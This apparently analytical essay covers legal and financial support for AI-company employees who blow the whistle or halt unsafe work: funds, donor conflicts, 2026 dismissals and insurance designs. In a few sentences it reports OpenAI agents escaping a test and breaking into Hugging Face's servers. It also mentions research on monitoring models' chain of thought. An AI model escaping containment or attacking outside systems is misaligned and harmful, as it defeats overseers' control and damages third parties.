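Suppose an engineer in San Francisco learns that her company has cut the testing of a new model from six weeks to one. The company still tells customers that it follows its published safety policy, which commits it to six weeks. She asks Third Opinion what a shorter test is likely to miss, and three weeks later the experts tell her that one week is too short for a model of that kind.

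She opens a new ProtonMail account on her own laptop, away from the office network, and writes to LASST. She says she works in AI in California, has a concern about safety testing, and is free after six on weekdays. AIWI tells applicants to leave out anything that might breach their duty of confidentiality, so she does not name the company or attach documents.

She can stay anonymous for the first consultation, which is privileged. But the lawyer will soon need her employer's name to check for conflicts of interest. The lawyer also notices that the company's statements to customers may be untrue, which gives her a stronger case than the danger alone would. LASST then helps her find a California employment lawyer.

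They discuss whether she should complain to her manager first. Astral Codex Ten warns that a company can easily connect an internal complaint with a later leak, and that some companies check how many times each employee opened a leaked document. She decides to report the matter to the state's attorney general. The company works out that she was the source and fires her.

Her lawyer now deals with the funds on her behalf, which helps to preserve privilege. He has worked 60 hours at $400 an hour. With $3,000 for a technical consultant and $500 in court fees, the bill comes to $27,500. LASST agrees to reimburse all of it, but she has to pay first, from her savings. For living expenses and counselling, LASST refers her to The Signals Network, where the application takes one or two days, according to AIWI. The network gives her $6,000 towards two months' rent and $1,500 for counselling.

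| | Loss or cost | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, consultant and court fees | $27,500 | $27,500 |
| Counselling | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Six months' pay | $150,000 | $6,000 |
| Unvested shares | $450,000 | $0 |
| Total | $629,000 | $35,000 |

Both funds agreed to everything she asked for, yet the grants cover less than 6% of her losses. The figures are invented, but any realistic figures for a well-paid engineer with unvested shares would be similar. The grants could still be worth far more to her than $27,500, because 60 hours of good legal work might persuade the company to settle.

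If the company refuses to settle, she will need a lawyer for a much longer case. With $600,000 in lost pay and shares at stake, a contingency lawyer would have to be certain of winning to break even on a case that takes 500 hours. If a grant paid for half the hours, a 50% chance of winning would be enough, so a partial grant could make it possible for her to sue. But the grant would cost $100,000, two-thirds of what LASST received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including the matching pledge.

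She would have a weaker claim on LASST's fund if she had refused to run the shortened tests without telling anyone why. The fund pays for costs that arise from whistleblowing, and stopping work over a safety concern may not count as whistleblowing on its own.

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

LASST's best-documented donor, Skype co-founder Tallinn, was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2023, Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reported that he considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading AI companies, but thought even conscientious companies could no longer keep AI under control. An Anthropic engineer who wants to report her employer might reasonably wonder whether LASST is the right place to go.

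Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve people assessed applicants on Tallinn's behalf. Nine agreed to be named, but three remained anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether those three work for an AI company or own shares in one. LASST's award was about 0.4% of the $34.92 million that the fund expected to distribute in the round, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

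Similar questions apply to the other funds. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has donated to The Signals Network. Nobody outside Psst can check what its unnamed individual donors own.

The people who run, fund and recommend this help know one another. AIWI publicly thanks Jennifer Gibson of Psst and Delphine Halgand-Mishra of The Signals Network, and it recommends both organizations' funds. It also thanks Nathan Labenz, an evaluator in Tallinn's round. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who endorsed Third Opinion at its launch, now works at Anthropic. The small size of the field matters to an insider who wants to keep her concern secret, though none of these connections is improper.

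There is no public evidence that a donor has influenced a case. It is more likely that a group would avoid cases that might upset its donors without anyone asking it to. LASST's account of its work gives this worry a little support. It has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring and revealed that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation, but it lists no work directed at Anthropic. LASST argues that xAI's change shows why public benefit corporations are not a reliable safeguard, and it names OpenAI as another example but does not mention Anthropic, which is also one. There is an innocent explanation, since OpenAI was the company trying to restructure and xAI was the one that had given up its status.

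This concern may grow as Anthropic's value rises. Many of its early investors and employees are sympathetic to effective altruism, and their shares are worth billions of dollars. Some people in the movement worry that this money will become the main source of funding for groups that monitor AI companies. Those groups might then be less critical of Anthropic than of OpenAI.

In response to broader criticism of his investments, Tallinn accepts that it is fair to ask why someone worried about AI invests in it, but he rejects the idea that AI would have developed much more slowly without him. He has described his approach as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the returns on making it safer. That explains why he funds groups like LASST, but not what would happen to an Anthropic engineer's application.

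The professional rules for lawyers are her best protection. In the United States, a lawyer paid by someone other than the client needs the client's informed consent, must keep her information confidential and must not let the payer direct the work. The client also decides whether to settle. That right matters with a fund like LASST's, which wants its cases to serve the public interest, because a confidential settlement might suit the client without informing the public.

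These rules protect clients, but they do not control which applicants a fund accepts. If a fund rejected an engineer to avoid upsetting a donor, she would probably never know, because it could tell her that her case was weak. She can ask at the start whether any major donor has a stake in her employer. If she does not like the answer, she can try another fund, but AIWI advises against telling several groups about a case unless it is urgent, because each additional group could leak it.

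## Resignations and dismissals at AI companies in 2026

In spring 2026 AIWI published case studies of six named insiders and sixteen anonymous disclosures. Two of the six are Daniel Kokotajlo and Frances Haugen. Of the other four, Jack Poulson resigned from Google over a censored search engine it was building for China, and Google pushed out Timnit Gebru after its executives blocked her research on the risks of AI. Shane Jones told regulators and senators that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla.

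Three of the six founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account. One, evidently Jones, kept his job. Krupski won both legal cases he brought but remains unemployed. He received about £10,000, less than 5% of the average loss in Kenny and Fotaki's survey.

AIWI reports that the company changed something in all six cases. This is less encouraging because AIWI drew its cases from public sources, keeping 22 of the more than 70 it reviewed, and an insider whose warning achieved nothing is less likely to have appeared in a newspaper. AIWI invited the insiders to comment on its accounts, though not all replied, and did not contact the companies. Some of the changes were modest. For example, Microsoft updated some of the image generator's safety features but never took it off the market. In its announcement, AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing California's SB 53, but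 a few paragraphs later describes the direct link as unknown.

AIWI could identify legal support for three of the six, and thinks this is probably an undercount because people don't always reveal that they had a lawyer. Comparing these three with the other three cannot show whether help changes outcomes, since the others may have had help too. Help can also come after the decision it seems to explain. Kokotajlo had already refused OpenAI's terms when Lawrence Lessig offered to represent him. A better test would compare what later happened to the people a support group accepted and those it turned away. The Signals Network could attempt this, but it picks cases partly for their public importance, so the two groups would differ from the start.

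The sixteen anonymous disclosures all reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI. In one, insiders revealed that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. People who stay anonymous rarely need money for a lawsuit, but they do need advice on how to avoid being identified, which is getting harder. According to one of the disclosures, OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories containing leaks with the company's Slack messages, emails and documents to work out which employees had seen the leaked information.

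According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on the attack in late August. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, found the report alarming and resigned on 8 September. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes him accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives".

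Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within days (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*). Other researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then gave warnings under their own names. Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. The Hugging Face attack had already frightened many of the same people, so this response was not entirely due to Coxon.

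NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested. Nobody has published the equity's value, and no existing fund would have replaced it. The reporters who covered his resignation named no lawyer, support group or donor that helped him.

Coxon may not have needed much help. He published his opinions about the danger rather than company documents, so he had less reason than most whistleblowers to fear a claim over confidential information. Anthropic had also said in 2024 that it was removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements. The terms of Coxon's departure are not public, but if they followed that promise, the pressure over such terms in 2024 helped him more than a grant could have.

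Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google in October, came closer to a safety halt. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes him as saying that his team at Google DeepMind was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and that he thought AI was already progressing too fast. O'Callahan had no wrongdoing to report and did not claim that Google had punished him, so the existing funds had almost nothing to pay for in his case.

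### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, also resigned, over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She told the BBC on 21 October that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month over the military work, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that British staff then checked their contracts and some found the same words. Kirsch said he had raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September and nothing had changed.

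British law limits such clauses. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in a worker's agreement to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show, for example, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. The British rule is broader than most American ones because the danger need not be illegal, so a warning about an unsafe model could qualify. Liguori and Kirsch resigned because they objected to Google selling lawful services to an army, and that complaint probably would not qualify.

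On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left, and on 3 November a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer extended the ban beyond employment. Publicity led Google to make a concession within days, as it had with OpenAI in 2024. But Google did not change existing contracts, so employees who signed them must rely on the company's assurance that it will not enforce the ban after they leave. One of these employees doubted that a court would uphold the ban and thought its purpose was to intimidate.

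A free legal opinion would be useful here because one memo could answer the dozens of people who have joined the internal discussion of the clause. It would have to come from a lawyer who knows English employment law. LASST's fund does not cover British cases, and Psst's lawyers are licensed in American states, so Psst would probably need to bring in someone else.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

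Around the end of September OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Their work included the "chain of thought", the notes that some AI models write while working out an answer. By reading these notes, people can sometimes see that a model is planning something it should not. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability. Wang was a co-author.

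In August 2026 Balesni and others wrote a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people could not see. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt through the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had put Korbak on the team working with METR, which had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak and Greenblatt talked on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

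On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began searching for the source. Balesni says investigators told him they suspected Greenblatt, who denies leaking anything to reporters. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their Signal messages to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called them to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

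Each of the three gives a different reason for the dismissal. The table combines what they told the Journal with their posts on X, as quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and by Financial Express.

| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
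| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

On 8 October the fired safety researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information and said that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* lists their recommendations, none of which concerned their own jobs or lost pay: OpenAI should keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with people outside the company.

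OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and agreed with the letter's point about monitoring. Associated Press (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no more specific reason for firing the researchers. The company told NPR that they had violated its policies more than once. By late October it was describing a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but it still had not published any details.

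OpenAI may be right. Employers often keep the reasons for a dismissal private, and the public knows only what the three researchers remember of conversations that OpenAI did not put in writing. But some of the company's statements are hard to reconcile. Wang says the only reason she was given was her access to the email, yet a spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with that access itself. The spokeswoman also said that Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals. Astral Codex Ten concluded in November that the accusations of leaking "now seem to be false", and that OpenAI had probably punished people who happened to be near the leak. That is a plausible guess, but it goes further than the public evidence.

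### What a lawyer could do for the three researchers

Reporters covering the dismissals named no lawyer, fund or donor supporting any of the three researchers, and mentioned no lawsuit. The researchers may have advisers who prefer to stay out of the news, and people considering a claim often say nothing about it.

A retaliation claim would depend on OpenAI's motive. In American employment cases, changing or inconsistent reasons for a dismissal can make a court suspect that the official reason is false. The three researchers give different accounts of what OpenAI told them, which would help their case if they could prove them. A lawsuit could also force OpenAI to hand over the records of its investigation, which may be the only way for outsiders to learn what the "significant breach of trust" was.

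Balesni wrote that part of him hoped the dismissals were "just a badly executed investigation" by people short of sleep after a difficult summer. If so, OpenAI was wrong about who had leaked, and those dismissed would not have a claim of this kind. American employers can generally fire people by mistake, as long as the real reason is not one the law forbids.

Their defence also fits whistleblower law awkwardly. Such laws protect disclosures, but the three say they told outsiders only what they were allowed to, which would make them employees doing their jobs. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, suggested they were whistleblowers in the remark that gave Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers* its title. Balesni's strongest argument would be that he had warned a board member and an executive about a danger. The pending federal bill would protect reports made inside a company,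 and The Legal 500 describes it as covering a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. It would not obviously protect what Korbak told METR, which is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI.

A written rule on what staff may tell outside assessors would prevent some of these disputes at no legal cost, and Korbak has asked companies to adopt one. In October Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its systems similar to what its own employees have, and told employees to share information with them. It excluded some categories of information, including its models' architecture (their internal design), because of the risk of leaks. An Anthropic engineer who shared Balesni's worry about a design that hid a model's reasoning would therefore still not be free to describe that design to METR.

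Legal advice would have been most useful to the three in the hour before they unlocked their phones, when a lawyer could have told them whether they had to comply and what they might lose by doing so. An employee who lets her employer read her messages to her own lawyer may lose legal privilege over them. Even if the company reads none of the messages, it may see whom she has contacted.

The standard advice for insiders is to use Signal on a personal phone, as Astral Codex Ten recommended in November for contacting Psst. This is still far better than using a work laptop, but the incident also showed that it does not help someone whose employer asks to see the phone. Korbak said disappearing messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley, but OpenAI's leaders cited them as a reason for firing him and Balesni. The deleted messages might also have shown that Korbak and his colleagues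 had leaked nothing.

### Advice for those who leave and those who stay

On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to win stronger safeguards and help workers collectively hold a company to its safety promises. The Irish Times reported that Mishkin encouraged people considering leaving to ask how they could use their leverage by staying. Astral Codex Ten writes that the coalition is already supporting interested employees and looking at other ways to organise. The coalition is not publicly known to offer lawyers, grants or replacement pay.

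The November post on Astral Codex Ten refers people who want to report something or resign to Psst, whose lawyers can also help someone threaten to quit unless the company meets a demand, or get public attention for their reasons when they quit. It refers those who stay to people organising AI company employees. An email to the organisers would not normally have the legal protection of a message to Psst's lawyers, so an employee should not put confidential information in it.

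The case for organising rests on the National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on unions and collective action. Employees can use it without a recognised union. The law protects "concerted activity", which can be as little as two workers acting together over their working conditions. A company cannot legally fire people just for joining such a group or planning demands together. According to the post, many safety issues are also workplace issues, such as the size of the safety team, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, and AI that could soon do the researchers' own jobs.

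This could help some engineers who stop work over safety. If a group refused to work until the company restored the safety team's staff, they could argue that the strike was about working conditions. If they refused to train a model only because it might endanger the public, they would probably lose their protection against dismissal. Even if a strike is lawful, the company can hire replacements and then have no jobs for the strikers to return to. The Act also excludes supervisors, so it may not cover senior researchers who manage others.

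According to Astral Codex Ten, these legal limits matter less for AI researchers than for other workers, because the best researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are very hard to replace. That argument is much stronger for a group of 50 than for a group of three. OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang during a public argument about AI safety, even though the dismissals were certain to make the news. A company willing to lose three specialists might well hesitate to lose a whole department, but nobody has tested this.

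The post also suggests that groups at rival companies could support each other. For instance, OpenAI's researchers might refuse to build a less readable kind of model in exchange for a promise from Anthropic's researchers to strike if Anthropic built one. Companies that made such an agreement among themselves could run into antitrust law. The post acknowledges that its example is on the edge of legality for employees too, so anyone who wants to try it should ask a labour lawyer first.

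In December Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, called for more people to hold AI companies to account. He wants staff to object loudly and clearly, and sometimes to resign and speak publicly, while journalists and well-informed outsiders add to the pressure. He argues that this pressure has worked remarkably well for the effort people have put into it, partly because companies fear losing staff they need.

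Wiblin asks Anthropic's staff in particular to oppose a draft federal bill that the company had been promoting privately. Under the draft, the federal government could stop a company from training a model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and the order would expire after 45 days. He also says the bill would override most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. If it also overrode the employee protections in SB 53, insiders would lose one of the few laws written for them. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

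The staff Wiblin addresses would be taking a real risk. AI researchers are harder to replace than most of the internal objectors in Dey and colleagues' fraud cases, but they may have far more unvested equity to lose.

### New offers of help in late 2026

AI insiders had plenty of public sympathy in the autumn of 2026. Casar promised to demand answers from OpenAI about the dismissals. The head of Guardrails Alliance, a political action committee that campaigns for AI regulation, said that people must fight to protect rank-and-file employees. The researcher Alex Turner called for whistleblower protections in a statement for a Senate hearing in October, at which Kokotajlo testified. *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026) had reported in September that New York's attorney general had asked AI workers to report dangerous conduct to the state. None of this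 covered insiders' legal fees, and from October to December nobody appears to have announced a new fund, pledge of money or standing offer of free lawyers for them.

LASST itself sued OpenAI in October over the Hugging Face attack, Mowshowitz reported. This shows that the group is willing to confront a leading AI company, but it makes LASST a more awkward choice for OpenAI staff. The company might treat an employee who contacted LASST as helping the other side in a lawsuit. LASST would also have its own reasons to want what she knows, so she should ask how it would keep her case separate from its lawsuit.

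Demand could easily exceed what the existing groups can provide. Ghaffary reports that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition in July calling for a way to slow AI development. If one in twenty of them later wanted a lawyer, that would be about 50 people, half the number of requests Psst received in its first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded or pledged $150,000 to LASST in 2025. Split among 50 people, that would be $3,000 each, or seven and a half hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour. That is enough for good advice before a resignation or disclosure, but not for a lawsuit afterwards.

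## Legal defence funds and insurance for people who halt work

An engineer deciding whether to stop a training run would want to know beforehand who will pay if the company fires her. LASST, Psst and The Signals Network cannot promise her support in advance, because they assess each case after it arises and can refuse anyone. Such a promise would have to come from an insurance policy, a strike fund or a term in her contract. No organisation is publicly known to offer AI staff any of these for halting work over safety concerns.

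### Proposals written for AI staff

The few proposals aimed at AI staff are sketches on internet forums, and none has a committed donor or full rules for deciding claims. *AI and integrity*, an Effective Altruism Forum post prompted by OpenAI's exit agreements, comes closest to proposing a fund. Its author wants donors to match 50% of the money that whistleblowers lose. The author admits that this might sound like "both an insult and a huge waste", but thinks that $500,000 or more affects what people are willing to do when they had counted on it for retirement, a house or a child's schooling.

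The author also sees an advantage in matching only half of what someone gives up. Giving up the other half shows that she means what she says, and the author thinks her account of why she left would be worth a lot to foundations that care about AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million, so half would have been about $1 million.

The same post proposes a yearly prize of about $100,000 for someone who has made a personal sacrifice to keep their integrity in AI. Judges would vote on the winner, and investigators would check the story until the organisers were at least 90% sure they would still endorse the choice in ten years. Both ideas reward people who speak out, so an engineer who stopped work and told nobody outside the company might receive nothing.

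Other writers have focused on getting people to stop work together. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a LessWrong post, proposes that employees publicly agree to resign if their company crosses certain red lines. A third party could keep the names confidential, tell the employer how many people had signed and perhaps decide whether the company had crossed a line. The post describes unvested equity as a serious obstacle, since nobody will give up millions of dollars over a minor incident and an employer will not believe a threat to do so.

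The post's one suggestion for outside money is that nonprofits hire people who would otherwise have to leave the United States after resigning, and that grant makers pay the legal bills. Only some nonprofits are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B work visas, not all of them as the writer says, but a worker who already holds an H-1B generally doesn't count against the cap again when she changes employer. Finding the money and the work is harder. The nonprofit would have to give everyone a genuine job, and the writer thinks that hiring perhaps dozens of people in the same week could be catastrophic for it. A commenter replied that union contracts already have answers to many of these problems, including strike funds, cash in place of shares, and shares that keep vesting during a strike.

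*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* describes a conditional pledge. Each signer would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for an agreed number of months if enough people at every leading company made the same promise. Names would become public only when the pledge took effect. Its author recognises that some researchers could not afford to go without pay, and that people on H-1B visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. He or she proposes no fund, but asks readers what support would make taking part easier.

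That support would be expensive. The post lists seven companies, from OpenAI to DeepSeek. If 50 people at each stopped work for three months, and each earned $400,000 a year, replacing their pay would cost $35 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give away about that much in its whole 2025 round.

The pledge would also allow people to use holiday, take a sabbatical or work only on safety, and some of these options involve no loss of salary. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who later resigned from Google DeepMind, did something similar alone. According to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she used her own sick leave and holiday to stop work on the day after Google announced a classified Pentagon contract in April 2026. She was objecting to military work rather than to a dangerous model. Calling in sick to protest gives an employer an easy reason to discipline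 the employee.

### What three different promises would cost

Suppose a researcher refuses to continue a training run and loses her job. She spends $200,000 on lawyers, the top of AIWI's range, and loses $400,000 in salary and $2 million in unvested equity, for a total loss of $2.6 million.

Suppose that 1,000 AI researchers form a pool to cover this, and that each has a 0.2% chance of such a loss in any year. The fair premium, which covers only expected claims, is 0.2% of $2.6 million, or $5,200. The pool collects $5.2 million a year, enough to pay the two expected claims. If ten members halt work together, their claims total $26 million, five times what the pool collects in a year.

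| | Loss per person | Fair yearly premium | Yearly income from 1,000 members | Ten claims together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal costs | $200,000 | $400 | $0.4 million | $2 million |
| Salary | $400,000 | $800 | $0.8 million | $4 million |
| Equity | $2 million | $4,000 | $4 million | $20 million |
| All three | $2.6 million | $5,200 | $5.2 million | $26 million |
| All three, with $20 million in equity | $20.6 million | $41,200 | $41.2 million | $206 million |

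Nobody has the data to say whether 0.2% is realistic. At 1%, the premium in the fourth row would be $26,000.

Paying legal costs is the cheapest promise and the easiest to keep. The money goes to lawyers, so members cannot profit from it, and the fund can cap the amount. Paying salary for a fixed period is also manageable. Covering both requires a premium of $1,200, and ten claims at once would total $6 million. The fund could stop paying salary when the member found another job, which might take a good AI researcher only weeks.

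Equity makes up 77% of the cost in the first example and 97% when the equity is worth $20 million. It is also hard to value, because shares in a private company have no daily market price and a member who moved to a rival might receive new shares that made up for the old ones. The Irish Times reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public within a year. That would give the shares a market price, but the fund would still have to choose which day's price to use. If it paid the price on the day of the halt, the member would lose out if the price later tripled. If it promised the price on the day the shares would have vested, it could not know in advance how much it would owe.

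A pool could deal with this by holding the company's shares. Employees with vested shares could pledge some of them, so that the pool's assets would rise and fall in value with the payments it had promised. But private companies often restrict share transfers, and the pool would own part of the company its members might need to oppose. That conflict of interest would be sharper than the one that already affects donors to whistleblower funds.

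### Cover in other occupations

Workers in other fields have long had protection against some of these losses. None of the arrangements in the table fits an AI safety halt exactly, and only the strike fund pays people for refusing to work.

| Arrangement | What triggers payment | Who pays | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union strike fund | A strike that the union has authorised | Members, through their dues | Unauthorised strikes; in some unions, recent members |
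| Legal expenses insurance in Germany and the UK | A legal dispute, such as one over a dismissal, with a reasonable chance of success | The policyholder | Lost pay; disputes that began before the cover; usually claims the policyholder caused on purpose |
| Doctors' defence organisations in the UK | A complaint, claim or investigation over a member's medical work | Members, through subscriptions | Whatever the organisation decides not to support |
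| Pilots' loss-of-licence cover | Loss of the medical certificate a pilot needs to fly | The pilot, a union or the airline | Misconduct, failed flying tests, self-inflicted injury and often known illnesses |
| Advance payment of directors' legal fees | A lawsuit or prosecution over a director's work for the company | The company | Usually lawsuits the director starts |

Strike pay is normally far below wages. When the United Auto Workers struck against Detroit's three big carmakers in 2023, it paid $500 a week, about 6% of the weekly pay of someone earning $400,000 a year. IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, ties strike pay to dues, which are 1% of a member's gross pay. A member on strike gets 12 to 14 times her monthly dues each week, depending on how long she has belonged. On $400,000 a year, that would be $4,000 to $4,700 a week, more than half her salary. A strike fund for AI staff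 would need a formula like IG Metall's to make much difference to them.

Legal expenses insurance is cheap in Germany partly because insurers can predict the bills. Lawyers' court fees follow a scale set by law and based on the amount in dispute, which the courts cap at three months' pay in dismissal cases. The United States has no such scale, so the same insurance would cost more there. In the UK, people often buy it as an extra on a home policy, with a limit of perhaps £50,000 or £100,000. The insurer usually pays only while a lawyer thinks the case is more likely than not to succeed. An employee's novel claim about refusing to train a dangerous model could easily fail that test.

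British doctors' defence organisations generally give help at their discretion instead of selling insurance contracts, so they can take on unusual cases but can also refuse to help. The Medical Defence Union declined to cover claims against Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon convicted in 2017 of harming patients with needless operations. His patients lost a source of compensation as a result, though few people would want doctors' subscriptions to protect him. A fund for AI workers with the same discretion could turn away an engineer who halted work if the halt embarrassed its supporters.

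Pilots' insurance has the clearest trigger for a payout, because an aviation authority or its doctors decide that the pilot cannot fly. The insurer doesn't have to judge the pilot's motives, though it may still check whether an exclusion applies. No equivalent body certifies that an engineer was right to stop a training run.

Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are incorporated, lets a company pay a director's legal bills while a case is still going on. The director must promise to repay the money if she turns out not to be entitled to it. Companies can do the same for ordinary employees, but many promise it only to directors and officers. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer accused of taking code from Goldman Sachs, argued that his title of vice president made him an officer, but a Delaware judge ruled against him in 2016 after years of litigation. Even a researcher with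 this right could use it only if someone sued or prosecuted her, and not to pay for her own lawsuit over a dismissal.

### What would worry an insurer

Insurance works best when claims are unrelated. If the 1,000 researchers decided independently, the pool would receive more than two claims, and so run short, in about one year in three. It would receive ten or more in about one year in 22,000. But researchers react to the same events. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and when Jacob Coxon resigned in September, some workers urged their executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times.

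Suppose instead that ten members halt together about once every five years, and that nobody halts otherwise. The average is still two claims a year, so the fair premium is still $5,200. If the group halted in the first year, the pool would have $5.2 million to meet $26 million in claims, and each person would get $520,000. The pool would need five years of premiums to cover the claims in full, and there is a 59% chance that the group would halt before then. A donor would have to put in about $21 million at the start for the pool to be able to pay in full from the first year.

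A pledge to stop together makes this problem worse because it aims to have everyone halt on the same day. An insurer would therefore want to limit claims from large group halts, even though these are the most likely to change a company's behaviour.

Unions can make a strike fund last longer by calling out only some of their members. In 2023 the UAW had about $825 million in its fund, enough to pay all 146,000 members at the three carmakers for about eleven weeks. It first called out about 13,000 of them and added plants later. AI staff could do something similar if those working directly on a dangerous model stopped while colleagues paid into a fund for them. They could also share the risk with nurses, pilots and engineers, whose disputes have little to do with AI. That could work for legal costs, which are similar across occupations, but other workers have no reason to insure an AI researcher's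 $20 million in shares.

People who plan to halt work are the most likely to join. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 researchers each have a 5% chance of halting and the other 980 each have a chance of about 0.1%. The average is still 0.2%, but the fair premium for someone in the larger group is only about $2,650, so paying $5,200 is a bad deal. If half of that group stayed out, the fair premium for everyone remaining would rise to about $7,650, and more would leave. If only the 20 remained, each would have to pay $130,000 a year.

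German insurers commonly make new customers wait three months before covering employment disputes, and IG Metall requires three months' membership before it gives strike pay. A waiting period would reduce this problem but could also exclude honest objectors, because an engineer who learns that a model is dangerous may have only weeks before the training run ends. It would be better to enrol people when they start work, ideally through a professional association that signs up all its members, because a company looking for leakers could use a list of people who had chosen to buy halt insurance.

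Cover may also make people more willing to halt work. If it tripled the chance of a halt to 0.6%, the fair premium would rise to $15,600. An ordinary insurer would try to prevent the extra halts, for instance by making members bear part of the loss. A donor who wants researchers to stop dangerous work might see some of those halts as the purpose of the scheme. Both would agree that the fund should not pay for frivolous halts. Matching only half the equity, as *AI and integrity* suggests, would discourage frivolous halts and cut the original premium to $3,200.

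Finally, insurance normally covers events outside the policyholder's control, and an engineer who halts work does so deliberately. Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the policyholder's "wilful act". California courts have mostly applied this to acts that were meant to harm someone or were harmful in themselves, so it might not apply to a conscientious halt. A policy could also cover dismissal, since that is the employer's decision. This would protect an engineer who is fired, but not one who resigns because she can no longer do the work in good conscience. Strike funds avoid this problem because unions set them up to support people who deliberately stop work.

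### Who decides that a halt was in good faith

A fund that pays people who halt work has to distinguish those who stopped because of a danger from those who wanted to leave anyway. If the fund covered all lost equity, a researcher who had accepted a job at a rival could announce a safety halt on her last day and claim $2 million for shares she had already decided to give up. The fund also has to judge people by what they knew when they stopped. An engineer who stops because a test indicates that a model can plan cyberattacks has acted in good faith, even if a later test reveals an error in the first.

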